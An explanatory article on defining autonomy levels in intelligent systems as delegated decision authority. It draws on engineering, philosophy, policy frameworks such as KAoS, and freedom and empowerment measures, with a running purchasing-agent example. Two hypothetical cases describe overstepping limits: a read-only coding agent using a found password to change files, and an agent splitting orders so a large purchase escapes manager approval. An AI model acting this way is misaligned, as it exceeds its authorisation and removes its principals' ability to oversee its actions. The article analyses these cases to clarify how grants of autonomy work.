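# Levels of autonomy as bounded decision authority in intelligent systems

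## What it means to define autonomy by decisions

In engineering, autonomy is the ability of a machine or program to perform a task without a person directing it in real time. Engineers and journalists use the word for driverless trains, uncrewed aircraft and warehouse robots, and lately for software that writes code or places orders by itself. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and philosophers and lawyers applied it to people long before anyone applied it to machines. According to *Autonomy*, a guide by law researchers at the University of Queensland, people in regulatory debates misunderstand each other because they understand the term differently.

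Few systems are autonomous in everything they do. A simple autopilot holds an aircraft's course and altitude, but people refuel the aircraft and fly the take-off. This is one reason to describe autonomy by decisions. It is usually clear who chooses an aircraft's route and who may overrule that choice, even though there is no good answer to whether the aircraft as a whole is autonomous.

### Agents, principals and operators

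An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. That is roughly the textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites alongside a narrower one for AI: a system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

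A decision is a choice among at least two courses of action available to the system, based on what it knows. A system with only one available course of action therefore makes no decision, and neither does one that picks at random, ignoring everything it has observed, even though nobody directed what it did.

The principal is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and gets its authority from. The term comes from economics, where the standard case is an owner who hires a manager. The operator deploys and configures the agent. Someone who installs an assistant on their own phone is both principal and operator. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a case where the roles are separate. A vendor runs an agent, and a customer holds the mandate over it, a revocable authorisation for the agent to act for the customer. The customer can end the agent's authority and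 the vendor can switch the agent off, but neither power includes the other.

In delegation, the principal hands the agent a decision that the principal could have made, usually on conditions. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, include among these conditions how much authority the agent gets, what oversight it works under and how control comes back. Writing as software engineers, they complain that such choices are currently buried in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. A principal may therefore delegate a decision without anyone recognizing it as one.

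### The Defense Science Board's definition

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which then takes action within specific boundaries. To establish that a machine is autonomous in this sense, one has to know who delegated which decision to it and the limits of that authority, as well as how the machine works.

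The board then separated autonomy from automation. A system under prescriptive rules that permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to compose courses of action and select among them in pursuit of goals, based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. Composing is the harder requirement. A drinks machine can be said to select, but only among courses its designer supplied, whereas a route planner puts together a route that nobody had written down.

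Other people set a lower threshold for autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, use the example of a toaster. A toaster on a timer is automated because it heats for the same number of minutes whatever the bread. They report a common view that a toaster that senses the browning and stops at the right moment already shows autonomy, because it responds to a change in its surroundings. The sensing toaster also looks automated by the board's test, since its rule to stop at a given shade permits no deviation.

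The Defense Science Board's earlier report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), defines autonomy differently, as a capability, or a set of capabilities, that makes an action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". This definition includes automatic action, which the 2016 study excludes. The emphasis also shifted from what the machine can do to what someone has delegated to it, although the 2012 task force had already warned against treating autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle.

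### The capability reading and the grant reading

Under the 2016 definition, a system must be able to decide and someone must have authorised it to do so. These requirements depend on different facts, and each one alone gives a different reading of "autonomy". On the capability reading, a system's autonomy is what it is able to decide. On the grant reading, it is what its principal has authorised it to decide, directly or through the operator.

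Goodrich and colleagues state the capability reading with unusual precision. They describe a task by its possible states, its goal states and a time limit. A robot's *behaviour potential* is the set of all sequences of states that its algorithm can bring about within the limit, from any starting state. Its *success potential* is the subset of those sequences that pass through a goal state. The ratio of the two sizes is the robot's *fulfilment*:

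fulfilment = |success potential| / |behaviour potential|

A robot with a fulfilment of 1 succeeds wherever it starts and needs no help. The formula doesn't include permission. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) is closer to the grant reading. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement, and treats that extent as the developer's choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two ratings, one for each reading. The capability rating informs the permitted level but doesn't determine it.

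A system's autonomy can be high on either reading and low on the other. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which uses the terms *self-sufficiency* (the capability to take care of oneself) and *self-directedness* (freedom from outside control), gives the example of NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers had advanced capabilities for acting by themselves, but a sizeable team of engineers managed them in detail because failure would have been very expensive and NASA did not fully trust those capabilities. The rovers therefore had a good deal of autonomy on the capability reading and little on the grant reading. A rover that had to wait for instructions from Earth at every step would have had no autonomy on the grant reading, however good its software.

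The two readings also differ, in the opposite direction, when a system acts without permission. Suppose a coding agent that is only allowed to read a company's files finds a password and uses it to change them. Under the capability reading, this counts as autonomy because the agent was able to make the decision. Under the grant reading, the agent never had any autonomy over those changes because nobody had authorised it to make them.

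The 2016 definition requires both ability and authorisation, so neither the waiting rover nor the trespassing coding agent is autonomous. That seems right for the rover but is awkward for the coding agent, because a machine that makes decisions nobody gave it is what many people fear when they hear the word "autonomous". It helps to use two terms. The *grant* sets out what the system may decide, giving its options and authority for each class of decision. *Exercised autonomy* is the set of decisions the system in fact makes without human involvement, which may be fewer or more than the grant covers.

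Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code, show how much the permission users give a single product can vary. By default the user approves each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Some of the difference may come from users changing a default they never liked, but either way they let the agent do more without approval as they gained experience with it.

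Anthropic also concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, but the evidence for this is weaker. Part of it comes from the longest stretches of uninterrupted work. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, without the jumps at each model release that one would expect if capability alone were driving it. Anthropic treats the length of a stretch as an imperfect proxy for autonomy (a faster model finishes the same work sooner), and the data come from one company's product.

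### Self-governance in philosophy

Moral philosophers mean something else by autonomy. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) describes it as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are in some sense one's own and not simply imposed by others. Accounts usually require competence (rational thought, self-control, freedom from systematic self-deception) and authenticity. On Harry Frankfurt's influential view, authenticity requires that a person endorse the desire that moves them. A smoker who wishes his craving for a cigarette did not move him lacks autonomy in that respect.

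Critics answer that a hypnotist could plant the endorsement along with the desire. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* lists this as the problem of manipulation, and it led John Christman to make autonomy depend partly on how a person acquired their desires. Machines do badly on such tests because their designers and operators set their goals. If planted desires disqualify a hypnotised person, it is hard to see how a purchasing program's preference for low prices could qualify. Under Kant's stricter standard, only a will that gives itself the law is autonomous, and a person who follows a law laid down by a ruler or a pastor is *heteronomous*. An agent that follows instructions is therefore heteronomous almost by definition.

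The older discussion can accommodate both engineering readings, though. Joel Feinberg identified four meanings of the word in moral and political philosophy: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express one's sovereignty over oneself. Capability corresponds fairly well to the capacity, exercised autonomy to the condition, and the grant to the rights, except that nobody lends a person the rights of self-government. Philosophers also commonly distinguish autonomy from freedom, the ability to act without constraint, and by that distinction much of what engineers call autonomy is closer to freedom.

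### Whether lent authority can be autonomy

The point about lending is also the main objection to the board's definition. If someone else gives an agent its authority and can take it back, perhaps the agent has no autonomy at all. In Ferreira's taxonomy, which builds on this idea, an agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it and *delegated* if somebody does, regardless of how broad the mandate is or where the agent's goals come from. By this test, a game-playing program that trains against itself is autonomous, while a coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, similarly warns that companies are progressively transferring decision authority to AI agents, but that this authority "should not be equated with autonomy itself".

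The usual objection to defining autonomy as complete independence is that nothing is completely independent. The Defense Science Board accepted that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes preferred to speak of autonomous capabilities. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a US Navy SEAL. People think of a SEAL on a mission as highly autonomous, yet he depends on his team, and the team depends on the Navy's wider mission and on other units nearby. Taxonomies of AI agents often include a fully autonomous type, but according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), no such agent is yet in operation. If "autonomous" meant completely independent, people would need another word for the difference between the SEAL and a recruit on parade.

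This argument works against anyone who demands complete independence. It works much less well against Ferreira, who does not demand it, since his self-training game program still has an owner who can shut it down. He distinguishes agents that answer to a principal from agents that do not, which matters because responsibility falls on the owner when there is no principal. But an agent that a business deploys to act for it counts as delegated whether it may spend 50 dollars or 50,000. Its spending limit is set in its mandate, and the grant reading is a way of examining that mandate. A person's autonomy gives other people a reason not to interfere, but the word loses that moral weight when it refers to a machine's grant, which gives the principal no such reason.

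### A thermostat, a chess program and a contractor

Bradshaw and colleagues credit the thermostat with an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness in its limited task. Goodrich and colleagues analyse a thermostat in a room with an air conditioner and no heater. The thermostat turns the air conditioner on when the temperature is at or above the target and off when it is below. With a powerful enough unit and 20 minutes, the room reaches the goal from every starting temperature in the range, so the thermostat's fulfilment is 1. Its behaviour potential is tiny, however, and they conclude that it is autonomous in the sense that it needs no human input, but not in the sense that it can do much.

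Under the 2016 definition, a thermostat is merely automated. It has two courses of action and responds to what it senses, but it does not decide between them, because its rule allows only one at any given temperature.

But something similar holds for a chess program. White has 20 legal first moves, and a simple program without any randomness will choose the same one every time it runs under the same conditions. The two cases differ in the content of the rule. The thermostat's designer wrote down the action for each condition, whereas the chess program's designer wrote a way of generating and comparing lines of play, and in most positions could not have named the move beforehand. This is composing and selecting in the board's sense. It also makes the line between automation and autonomy less sharp than the board's wording suggests, because a designer can sometimes replace a search with a table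 of answers without changing the behaviour, as chess programmers already do for endings with few pieces. The matter is simpler on the grant reading, where the program may decide only which legal move to play, and may do so on its own.

A human contractor fits the definition easily. A builder who renovates a kitchen decides the order of the work and whom to hire, but he needs the client's consent for extra costs and must follow the building code. He is able to knock through a wall that the contract leaves standing, but he has no authority to do so. Unlike the chess program, he agreed to these terms and could have refused the job.

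Philosophers disagree about how such an agreement affects a person's autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require *substantive independence*, so that a person who has freely chosen to live under severe command is still not autonomous. Others object that this reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist happens to approve of. Describing the builder's grant doesn't require settling this dispute, because the contract fixes what he may decide whichever side is right.

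### The purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a software agent to buy parts. The company is the principal, and it is also the operator because it deployed and configured the agent itself. The agent finds 120 offers for one order.

| Offers | Number | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved supplier, at most 5,000 dollars | 60 | Accept one alone |
| Approved supplier, more than 5,000 dollars | 20 | Accept one if a manager approves |
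| Supplier not approved | 40 | Nothing; the company forbids these |

Suppose also that the company has told the agent about these rules but has not enforced them in the ordering software, which would transmit an acceptance of any offer on the list. The agent can then accept any of the 120 offers, but only 80 are permitted options, and it may decide alone on 60 of those. A report that the agent "can choose among 120 offers" would be true on the capability reading but badly misleading on the grant reading.

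*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives this kind of arrangement a formal shape, the *delegation envelope*. The envelope D is the set of those available actions A that pass four tests together:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Roughly, the tests require an action to fit what the principal meant (semantic, σ), rest on enough evidence (evidentiary, ε), follow the procedure (procedural, π) and stay within what the institution allows (institutional, ι). The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must abstain or escalate outside it. Escalating means passing the decision to a human or another system. In the example, the 60 cheaper offers are inside the envelope, the 20 more expensive ones are at the boundary and the 40 forbidden ones are outside. The formula only determines whether an action is inside the envelope, so someone still has to specify where asking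 begins. The company does that with its 5,000-dollar limit.

A second version of the envelope covers cases where the agent is unsure whether an action passes the tests. It allows an action only if the probability of passing all four reaches a threshold, and the threshold never falls as the stakes rise. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether an approved supplier's new subsidiary counts as approved. The company could let the agent accept a $90 offer from the subsidiary if the offer is fairly likely to pass, but require near certainty for a $4,900 offer.

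## Constraints and the freedom they leave

A constraint is anything that removes options from a system. The purchasing agent starts with 120 offers, and the company's rule against unapproved suppliers takes away 40 of them. One can treat a constraint C as the set of options that satisfy it. Applying C to a set of options A leaves the options that belong to both:

A ∩ C

A constraint can therefore never add an option, and the order in which several constraints apply makes no difference. A company ends up with the same offers whether it filters by supplier or by delivery date first. The 5,000-dollar limit works differently, because it still permits more expensive offers and changes only who decides on them.

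Some constraints, such as a supplier running out of stock, reduce what the agent can do, and others reduce only what it may do.

### Possible, permitted and obligated actions

*An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes an agent along two dimensions. The descriptive dimension covers the actions the agent is capable of in a given situation, and the prescriptive dimension covers the actions that rules allow or require. These correspond to self-sufficiency and self-directedness, terms Bradshaw and others later applied to the Mars rovers.

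The account begins with the *potential actions*, which are all the actions the software has a name for. An action needs a name only if some rule might concern it. The *possible actions* are the potential actions that somebody could conceivably carry out in the present situation. Any one agent is capable of only some of these, depending on its abilities (knowledge and skills) and its resources. For example, a purchasing agent that knows how to place an order but has lost its network connection has the ability but lacks a resource. Two agents may also be capable together of something neither can do alone.

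The *permitted actions* depend on the rules in force. An authority may impose a rule, or agents may agree to one among themselves. Actions that are possible and permitted are *available*. Of the purchasing agent's 120 possible offers, 80 are available. An action can also be permitted but impossible, as when a manager authorises an order from a supplier whose warehouse has burned down.

The *obligated actions* are those the rules require. An obligation is also a constraint, because it removes the option of leaving the action undone. Suppose the company requires the agent to accept the cheapest approved offer whenever stock runs low. The agent then has no decision to make. Meeting obligations also uses up resources, which can reduce what an agent is able to do. If the agent has to check every supplier against a fraud database, some offers may expire before it gets to them.

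Jung and colleagues list four ways to widen the range of actions an agent can carry out: removing obstacles in its surroundings, extending its permissions, giving it outside help and releasing it from obligations. The operator's choice among them matters because extra permissions, for example, don't help an agent whose problem is a lost network connection.

### Changing the rules while an agent runs

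Jung and colleagues put this account into practice with KAoS, a set of software services that regulates agents through four kinds of *policy*. An administrator can add, change or remove policies while the agents are running, without altering the agents' code or relying on their cooperation. The method therefore also offers protection from agents that are badly written or malicious.

| Policy | Effect | Example for the purchasing agent |
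| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | May order from approved suppliers |
| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | May not order from Supplier X |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | Must log every order |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | Need not log orders under 50 dollars |

Every policy names a class of actions, and the administrator can limit it to particular agents or circumstances. When an agent attempts an action, KAoS checks whether it belongs to a class that a policy covers. Suppose the company learns that Supplier X is insolvent. The administrator adds a policy forbidding orders from X, and the agent's next order to X fails, although its program hasn't changed. If X recovers, the administrator deletes the policy and the agent can order from X again. Adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds on the hardware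 of the time. The settings of current AI agents, such as lists of allowed tools, also change an agent's options from outside.

Policies can conflict, unlike simple filters. In one example from Jung and colleagues, a policy allows an agent to communicate with everyone in a group, and a new policy forbids it to communicate with one member. KAoS detects the overlap and uses the policies' priorities and the dates of their last updates to determine which one prevails. If these don't resolve the conflict, the administrator must do so by deleting a policy, changing its priority or having KAoS rewrite it to remove the overlap.

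Policies can also cause trouble without conflicting. One policy might forbid the agents in a department to communicate with each other, while another forbids them to communicate with anyone outside it. Together, the two policies leave the agents unable to communicate at all. The 2004 version of KAoS could not yet warn an administrator about such combinations.

An agent bound by many policies can query KAoS to find out what it may still do. With *Learn Options*, the agent describes part of an action and gets back the missing elements, such as a credential it lacks. With *Make Compliant*, it submits a forbidden action and is told what to change, such as which recipients to remove from a message. Without these queries, it would have to find its permitted options by trial and error.

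Most software of this kind plans what an agent should do, whereas KAoS only restricts what it may do. Jung and colleagues defend this choice with a comparison from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. A traveller with a map copes better with disturbances than one with a list of directions, because the map leaves other routes open.

### Counting the options

The simplest way to measure the freedom that constraints leave is to count the remaining options. Two economists, Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that anyone who accepts three plausible conditions has to use this rule. The conditions, as Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) sets them out in *Freedom of choice*, apply to a ranking of sets of options:

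- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom.
- **Strict monotonicity:** a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

Indifference means that {a} and {b} offer equal freedom. Independence preserves the tie when c is added to both sets, so {a, c} and {b, c} also offer equal freedom. The same reasoning ties {b, c} with {b, d}, and repeating such steps shows that any two pairs are tied. The argument extends to sets of three, four and so on. Strict monotonicity ranks {a, b} above {a}, and adding c to both ranks {a, b, c} above {a, c}. A larger set therefore always offers more freedom than a smaller one.

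By this rule, the purchasing agent, which may accept 60 offers alone, has less freedom than an agent that may accept all 120. (The option of buying nothing would add one to each count.) It does not follow that the agent is half as free, because the theorem yields only an order. To get a quantity, one has to choose a scale. A convenient one is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, in bits:

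log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits

log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits

Halving the number of options removes one bit of freedom, whether the number falls from 120 to 60 or from 2 to 1. A single option leaves zero bits, since there is nothing to decide.

### Options that are nearly the same

Suppose 59 of the 60 offers are for the same bolt from the same supplier, at prices a cent apart. The agent still scores 5.9 bits, although in practice it has two offers to choose from.

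The problem comes from the independence condition. A set containing only steel bolts ties with a set containing only aluminium bolts at 100 dollars, because each has one option. Adding aluminium bolts at 101 dollars to both gives one set a choice of metals and the other a choice between nearly identical prices, yet independence requires them to tie again. Pattanaik and Xu conceded that the condition ignores how similar the options are, and called this its "major failure".

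Klemisch-Ahlert examined several repairs. One is to give each option a weight and add up the weights, so that options nobody could reasonably accept count for little. This drops the indifference condition and requires somebody to choose the weights. She also found that if nobody chooses them, the only comparisons left are those between a set and a part of itself, because these are the only ones on which all weightings agree.

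That is enough for some questions about constraints, because a constraint always leaves part of the original set. Everyone can agree that 60 of the 120 offers give less freedom than all 120. But there is no such agreement on whether an agent restricted to the 60 cheapest offers is freer than one restricted to the 60 fastest, unless one group contains the other.

Her other repair uses the range of the options. Each offer is a point on a chart of price against delivery time. A new offer adds freedom only if it lies outside the *convex hull* of the existing ones, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Of the 59 bolts that differ only in price, the cheapest and the most expensive span the whole range, so the 57 in between add no freedom.

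This works for the bolts but excludes too much in other cases. If one offer is cheap and slow and another is expensive and fast, an offer exactly halfway between them counts as adding no freedom, even if it is the one the company wants. One of Klemisch-Ahlert's arguments for the convex hull is that a person who chooses repeatedly can mix the extremes and so reach the middle on average. That is reasonable for a company that orders bolts every week, but it doesn't help one that needs a single machine. She also considers combining the criteria, for instance by comparing ranges first and then numbers.

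### Empowerment

Computer scientists working on artificial agents took another approach and looked at what the options lead to. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, considered counting an agent's actions and found it inadequate, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results. They proposed to treat the agent's actions as messages that it sends into the world, and its later sensations as the messages that arrive. *Empowerment* is the capacity of this channel:

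E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the action and S is what the agent senses afterwards. Their mutual information, I(A; S), is the average number of bits of information that S provides about A. The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) over actions, because empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it tends to do. If all actions have the same effect, S carries no information about A, so empowerment is zero. For a horizon of n steps, A is a sequence of n actions and S is what the agent senses after the last one.

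In a world without chance, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. They illustrate this with a maze in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, but even without walls these end on only 61 different squares.

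Suppose the purchasing agent's 60 offers come down to three grades of part and four delivery weeks, and differ in nothing else the company can observe. The agent can then produce 12 distinct outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits. The counting rule gave 2.3 bits more because it included duplicate offers.

Chance lowers the figure further. Suppose an agent has two offers, one promising delivery this week and the other next week. If each delivery has a one-in-ten chance of coming in the wrong week, the choice is worth about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if both suppliers were punctual. If each delivery is equally likely to come in either week, the figure is zero, because it makes no difference which offer the agent accepts.

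Klyubin and colleagues ran a simulation in which an evolutionary search designed the movements of an agent on a grid. The search could give the agent up to ten movements, with a small penalty for each one. The agent's sensor had 16 possible readings, so its empowerment could not exceed 4 bits. Near the centre of the grid, the best designs reached 4 bits over four steps with only four movements, so further movements would have added options without adding control.

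The measure depends on which outcomes count as distinguishable. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. Someone who looks only at the page sees the same result either way, but someone who also feels which hand moved can tell the two apart. They use the agent's own sensors to decide which outcomes differ. For a purchasing agent, the company's records seem a more natural choice. Records of grade and week give 12 outcomes, but including the price to the cent could bring the number back to 60.

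Empowerment therefore answers only part of the objection to counting. It merges outcomes that the sensor can't distinguish, but it counts slightly different outcomes as fully separate if the sensor can detect the difference.

### How much the outcomes matter

A larger gap is that empowerment ignores the value of outcomes. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent living in the dark can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, and the flash counts towards its empowerment even if it is useless. Likewise, an agent that chooses among 12 colours of packaging has about 3.6 bits of empowerment, while an agent that decides only whether to stop a production line has 1 bit, although companies would usually be more reluctant to delegate the second decision.

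*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) examines how well an agent can do if it learns its goal only after arriving in a given state. In a world with finitely many states, and with goals that are no more likely to favour one state than another, empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward, and higher empowerment raises that minimum.

The guarantee fails if some outcomes matter more than others. An agent can then have unlimited empowerment and gain almost nothing from it, because what it controls matters little, as with the choice among packaging colours. The guarantee also fails in continuous worlds where a small change in outcome makes only a small change in reward. There an agent may be able to produce thousands of distinguishable outcomes with nearly the same value, such as prices a cent apart.

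Even where the guarantee holds, more empowerment doesn't always mean more reward on average. In one example, an agent can reliably reach either of two states from one starting point. From another, it can aim for any of three states but sometimes lands in the wrong one. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but the agent would get more reward on average from the second.

These results are relevant to attempts to measure AI agents by their empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates empowerment from an agent's text interactions and proposes it as a proxy for capability. The paper links empowerment to expected reward by assuming that rewards are uniformly distributed, which is seldom true of real tasks.

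That paper also measures *effective* empowerment, the influence that an agent's actual behaviour has on its future, rather than the *potential* empowerment that Klyubin and colleagues defined. In Ji and colleagues' example, a hiker on a mountain peak with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment, while effective empowerment comes from actually taking different trails. This resembles the difference between a grant and exercised autonomy, but neither quantity accounts for which actions are permitted. Measuring the freedom within a grant requires restricting the calculation to permitted actions, as with the 60 offers above.

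Empowerment is also measured over only a fixed number of steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that it therefore misses important "non-local information" about an agent's control. For example, two offers may leave the same 12 outcomes open next week, although one ties the company to a single supplier for three years. The paper instead uses a measure of *power* based on the rewards an agent could reach. This measure can reflect the three-year contract, but it requires assumptions about which goals are likely, which Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to avoid.

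### Limits on totals

The constraints so far apply to one action at a time. A monthly budget applies to a total. If the agent has already spent s dollars and the budget is B, an order a with cost c(a) is permitted only if

s + c(a) ≤ B

When an agent has a fixed total budget, its permitted options depend on what it has already spent. If the budget is 20,000 dollars and the agent has placed four orders of 4,000 dollars each, it can no longer accept an offer above 4,000 dollars, even though the rules have not changed.

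Without such a limit, a series of permitted orders can produce a result that no one approved. Suppose the company needs 40,000 dollars' worth of valves. A single order of that size would require a manager's approval, but the agent finds ten lots at 4,000 dollars each from approved suppliers and buys them all. Each order is below 5,000 dollars, so the agent has broken no rule, yet the company has spent 40,000 dollars without a manager's approval. The agent may not have intended to avoid the approval requirement, since the small lots may have been cheaper.

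A budget of 20,000 dollars would stop the agent after five orders of 4,000 dollars, if the tally includes all its spending. Two agents with separate budgets of that size could still spend 40,000 dollars between them. A single agent can also exceed its budget by sending orders simultaneously. If it has spent 16,000 dollars and sends two 4,000-dollar orders at once, and the software checks both before recording either, both pass and the total reaches 24,000 dollars.

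A measure of freedom must account for later decisions to capture the effect of a budget. Suppose an agent will place two orders, each for either 2,000 or 5,000 dollars. A budget of 8,000 dollars leaves both choices open for the first order, so counting the options at that point shows no loss. But the budget rules out one of the four possible sequences, two orders of 5,000 dollars. If only total spending matters, the number of possible outcomes falls from three (4,000, 7,000 or 10,000 dollars) to two (4,000 or 7,000), and empowerment over two steps falls from about 1.6 bits to 1.

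A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. An agent might stay within its budget every month and always accept the cheapest offer, each time from the same supplier. After two years, the other suppliers have stopped bidding. Nobody authorised the agent to make the company dependent on one supplier, and a tighter budget would not have prevented it. A cap on each supplier's share of the orders might have, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

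KAoS partly supports rules of this kind, because its policies can refer to the "previous history" of an action. Its *Get Consequences* query, which Jung and colleagues were still developing, would examine the actions that become possible after a given action, then the actions after those, to a chosen depth. The number of cases makes this difficult. If the same 60 offers are open for each of five orders, there are 60⁵ sequences, or nearly 778 million. Even a complete search would miss the dependence on one supplier unless someone had listed it as a result to look for.

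## The kinds of decision a system may make

The purchasing agent that always took the cheapest offer had authority to choose offers, but not to decide how many suppliers the company would have. A grant of authority to "decide alone" must therefore specify which decisions it covers. One order can involve choosing the part, quantity, supplier, delivery date and contract terms, and a company might delegate some of these choices and keep the others.

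Decisions can be classed by subject or consequence. Sorting by subject (purchasing, hiring, travel) is the easiest to understand, but it puts trivial and major decisions in the same class, such as reordering printer paper and signing a ten-year contract for steel. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways of sorting, which can group decisions from different subjects.

### Four stages of a decision

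Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The model was meant to help them choose which functions to automate and how far. This choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

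A company could use the stages to write a grant for its purchasing agent:

| Stage | Work | Who settles it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | Search marketplaces, ask for quotes | Agent |
| Analysing information | Estimate costs and the risk of delay | Agent |
| Selecting a decision | Pick an offer | Manager, from the agent's shortlist |
| Carrying it out | Place the order | Agent |

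Under this grant, the manager chooses the supplier, but only from the offers the agent shortlists. If the agent finds 120 offers and shortlists three, it has already ruled out 117, perhaps including the one she would have picked. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* counts interpreting and prioritising information as a form of delegated authority in its own right, and gives identifying risky suppliers as an example.

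Some stages contain no decision. A sensor that records the temperature every minute acquires information without choosing anything, though an agent may have to choose which 3 of 20 marketplaces to search. Stages can also overlap. To get a quote for valves, the agent has to send a message, which tells the supplier that the company needs valves and may lead it to raise its price. A rule that restricted only the last stage would not cover that message.

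In a 2020 paper on the STS Roundtable website, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that the four stages refine the older scales of automation but still imply that full automation is the goal. Designers may well read the model that way, but it doesn't rank a fully automatic system above one that stops at analysis. His stronger objection is that the scales only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. Yet a spreadsheet that recalculates a budget automatically gives a manager more control over spending than she had with a pencil.

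### Following a plan, making one and choosing goals

Decisions also differ in how much of the task the principal has left open. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, represent a task as a pair:

x = (α, g)

Here α is an action and g is the state of the world it brings about. In *closed* delegation, the principal specifies the whole task and expects the agent only to carry it out, as in "order 500 bolts from Supplier A today". In *open* delegation, the principal leaves part of the task unspecified, and in the extreme case gives only g, as in "make sure we don't run out of bolts". The agent must then find a plan and sometimes choose between several. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these delegated decisions the agent's *discretion*.

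The principal can also let the agent decide whether and when to act. "If stock falls below 200, order 500" states the condition in full, but "order more if necessary" leaves the agent to judge what counts as necessary.

This gives three levels of autonomy. An agent with *executive* autonomy may decide only how to execute the plan it received. With *planning* autonomy, it may choose its own plan for a goal that the principal set, and with *goal* autonomy, it may have or find its own goals. Falcone and Castelfranchi analyse only the degrees below goal autonomy.

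They also explain why principals so often delegate planning. Sometimes the principal wants to save effort, but often the principal cannot specify the task because doing it well takes local, up-to-date knowledge. A manager who writes instructions on Monday doesn't know which supplier will be out of stock on Thursday. But if a principal divides a plan among several agents and leaves each part open, the agents may carry out a plan that nobody knows in full.

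Around a decade earlier, the engineer Bernard Zeigler had also graded autonomy. His *High autonomy systems* (1990) presented autonomy as a design goal that calls for both control theory and artificial intelligence. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) gives three levels from Zeigler's 1990 work: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives.

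Both schemes put the choice of goals at the top. They differ below that because Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels fit the reading of autonomy as a grant, while Zeigler's fit the reading of it as a capability. A navigation program that computes a route once and never revises it has planning autonomy but doesn't reach Zeigler's second level. A pump that speeds up when the water rises adapts to its environment but doesn't choose a plan.

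### Means and ends in a vague instruction

Many principals would say that they set the goals and delegate the choice of how to reach them. Suppose the company tells its purchasing agent to "cut our supply costs". The agent can buy a part from Supplier A or Supplier B, and each failed part costs the company 300 dollars in repairs.

| Supplier | Price | Failure rate | Expected repairs | Price plus repairs |
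| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 dollars | 1 percent | 3 dollars | 13 dollars |
| B | 8 dollars | 3 percent | 9 dollars | 17 dollars |

If "supply costs" means what the company pays its suppliers, B is cheaper by 2 dollars, but if it includes repairs, A is cheaper by 4. The company never told the agent which meaning it intended, so when the agent picks a supplier, it also decides what the goal is. The agent could also satisfy the instruction by letting stocks run down or by buying a lower grade of steel, and each would give the company yet another goal.

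*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* handles such cases by separating who owns a goal from who interprets it. As autonomy rises over five levels, the agent takes primary responsibility first for execution, then for forming tasks, then for breaking the goal into sub-goals, and at the top two levels for interpreting the goal. Humans own the goal at every level. But when an instruction is as vague as this one, ownership may give the company little control. The company can correct the agent, but if nobody compares the repair bills with the invoices, the company will pursue low invoice prices without having chosen to.

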